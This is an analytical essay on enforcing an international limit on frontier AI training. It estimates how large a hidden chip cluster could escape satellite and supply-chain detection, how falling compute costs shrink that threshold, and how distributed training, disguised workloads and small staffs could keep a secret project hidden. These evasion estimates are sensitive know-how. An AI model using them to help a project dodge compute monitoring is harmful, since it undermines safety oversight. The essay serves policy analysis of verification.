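Investigators can look for the chips or for the buildings that house them. Koopmanschap and Barten use figures from Epoch AI, which counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Epoch AI used public sources to trace 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them. Another 1.1 million were in China, and 3.4 million belonged to smaller or unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for. The largest hidden cluster could therefore have roughly a million chips at most, and only if one owner held them all.

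Large data centres are conspicuous because they need so much cooling. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and has big cooling equipment attached to a fairly small building. One program that recognises data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts in its test sample and missed all four smaller ones. The cooling equipment for 1,000 chips looks like that of a hotel or hospital, and 100 chips fit into a shipping container.

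Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that investigators could find most sites with more than 10,000 H100 chips if nobody were trying to hide them. If an owner were trying to hide a site, investigators could not rule out one with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though hiding 100,000 would be difficult. The 10,000 figure is based on a single study of public images. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

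These estimates suggest that a ban at 10²⁷ operations is much easier to enforce than one at 10²⁴. A project would have to hide tens or hundreds of thousands of chips to break the first, but could break the second with fewer than 300. MIRI's limit therefore depends on tracking almost every chip, and its proposal would monitor any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. But a high limit permits more dangerous models, so negotiators cannot choose it just because it is easy to check.

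In July 2026, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario in which the United States and China agree to slow AI development and check each other's data centres. A supplement quoted in the discussion of *Additional research for Plan A* estimates that China could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute without the United States getting unambiguous evidence. This 80% confidence range assumes that China began a year before the deal. The middle estimate is 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before allowing for the chance that someone discovers the project later.

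According to Rodriguez and Cox's summary of the plan, a project using smuggled chips could not keep pace with the open ones because it would have less than a hundredth of the world's compute. But the scenario is set in 2029, when chips are far more plentiful, and the project's 1.5 million H100-equivalents are probably more than a frontier training run needs today. The project would be behind the open laboratories of 2029 but could still build something more powerful than any current model. If a deal were made sooner, while the world has fewer chips, there would be fewer to hide.

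The time it would take to find a hidden project is even less certain. Wasil and colleagues (2024) say in *Verification methods for international AI agreements* that good verification should give warning before a country gains a meaningful advantage. None of these estimates includes how many months detection would take.

### Falling costs and scattered training

Belrose's claim that enforcement would get harder with time has strong support. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score was falling about 13-fold a year. That figure mainly describes the cost of using a model, which can fall faster than the cost of training one. *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (Kembery, 2024) cites an older estimate that the compute needed to train a model to a given level of language ability halves about every 8.4 months, which is about a 2.7-fold fall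 each year.

Suppose a dangerous model needs 290,000 H100s now, and investigators can find only sites with more than 10,000. The requirement has to fall 29-fold before a project can escape detection. If more efficient methods reduce it 2.7-fold a year, this would take about three and a half years. At 13-fold a year, it would take about 16 months. Faster chips would shorten both periods. A ban on research would lengthen them, because fewer people would be looking for more efficient methods.

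The same arithmetic weakens PauseAI's claim that groups other than states could not secretly gather enough resources to build human-level AI until at least a decade after large companies had built it. Even at the slower rate, a model that first needed a million chips would need about 10,000 within five years. PauseAI also wants to pause improvements in algorithms and hardware, but concedes that rules on algorithms are harder to enforce.

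A project could also spread its training over many small sites, as the Bitcoin miners did. This is harder for AI because the sites have to exchange far more data, although new training methods need less. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* argues that inspecting one site could reveal its links to the others, so the whole operation would be very unlikely to stay secret. MIRI has an interest in showing that its treaty would work, and some of the necessary tools are unproven. Ansari reports that software can recognise AI training from a data centre's records with 95% accuracy when the operator cooperates. Nobody has systematically tested the software against operators who disguise their work, and it performs worse when an operator divides the training among several providers.

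### Staff who might report a secret project

Legitimacy probably matters most among the people a secret project would have to employ, because they can reveal what its chips are for, which a satellite can't. Five of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include protection for whistleblowers. Scher and Thiergart rate human sources, such as spies, leaks and interviews, as highly feasible within a year.

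Even a small willingness to report can make secrecy difficult. Suppose a project has 500 staff, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of reporting it in a given year. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 39%

in the first year, and about 78% over three years. If the staff thought the ban was fair, each might be more likely to report, and the project would be exposed sooner.

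The assumption that people decide independently whether to expose a secret project is weak. Staff at Biopreparat, the Soviet weapons organisation, knew little of each other's work and feared the security police. It had about 32,000 people and ran for some 15 years before Vladimir Pasechnik defected, which is roughly one important defection per half a million person-years. At that rate, a 500-person AI project would have about a 0.1% chance of exposure each year. Whistleblower protection would therefore help most in democracies and least in the countries where a large secret project is most likely.

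Secret development depends on whether researchers would join it as well as whether they would report it. One critic of MIRI's proposal suggested that drug cartels might buy idle AI chips and recruit researchers who rejected the ban. A member of MIRI's team replied that few people have the necessary skills and that both the law and social pressure would discourage them from defecting. The team roughly estimates that the leading companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to progress. Neither side has evidence about how many would refuse to join a secret project. If most researchers considered the ban absurd, social pressure could instead encourage defection by making defectors look brave.

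AI may reduce the number of people who have to keep quiet. AI systems already write most of the code at leading laboratories and do a growing share of the research. If 50 people could do the work of 500, and each was as willing to speak as before, the chance of a report in the first year would fall from 39% to about 5%.

### Inspectors and the cost of inspection

Unlike satellite surveillance, on-site inspections need a government's permission. Inspectors who see only what a government declares can miss secret work, as they did with Iraq's undeclared nuclear sites. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack et al., 2025) argues that countries could verify rules for data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. Under its proposal, they would put checking hardware in data centres and build a jointly trusted facility to analyse the results without exposing private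 data. Ansari is less optimistic about hardware, and finds that the devices a treaty needs most are the least developed. One estimate is that meters built into chips would take 18 months to four years to develop, then another four years to become widespread.

Some objections would remain even if the equipment worked. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that Plan A's checks still require each side to trust the inspectors, the monitoring hardware and the other side's first declaration of its chips, and to believe that the other is not using inspections to spy. A government might accept the treaty's aim and still refuse on those grounds.

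Export controls could make this harder. PauseAI's plan relies on the United States and its partners to deny chips to uncooperative states, and China has been protesting against their use of that power since 2022. Chinese officials might see a treaty enforced this way as an attempt to make the American lead permanent. They would be more likely to believe the treaty was meant for safety if American companies faced the same limits and Chinese inspectors could visit American data centres.

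Intrusive checks could also make the rule less legitimate at home. Belrose fears that enforcing a worldwide pause would increase the risk of permanent global tyranny, and Bostrom lists a more totalitarian future among the dangers. Kembery warns more generally that overregulation could harm liberal democratic values. Supporters of a pause reply that governments already control nuclear material and dangerous chemicals without running police states, and that large data centres are no harder to control.

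That reply is convincing as long as only large data centres matter. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, most of which have owners with lawyers and experience of regulators. The same source estimates between 10,000 and 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts, the size of a site with about 100 H100s. A limit of 16 H100s would also cover university departments and small firms that have no intention of building a dangerous model. As training becomes cheaper, regulators who want to keep the same level of safety will have to inspect more of these departments and firms, which will have better reason to question the inspections.
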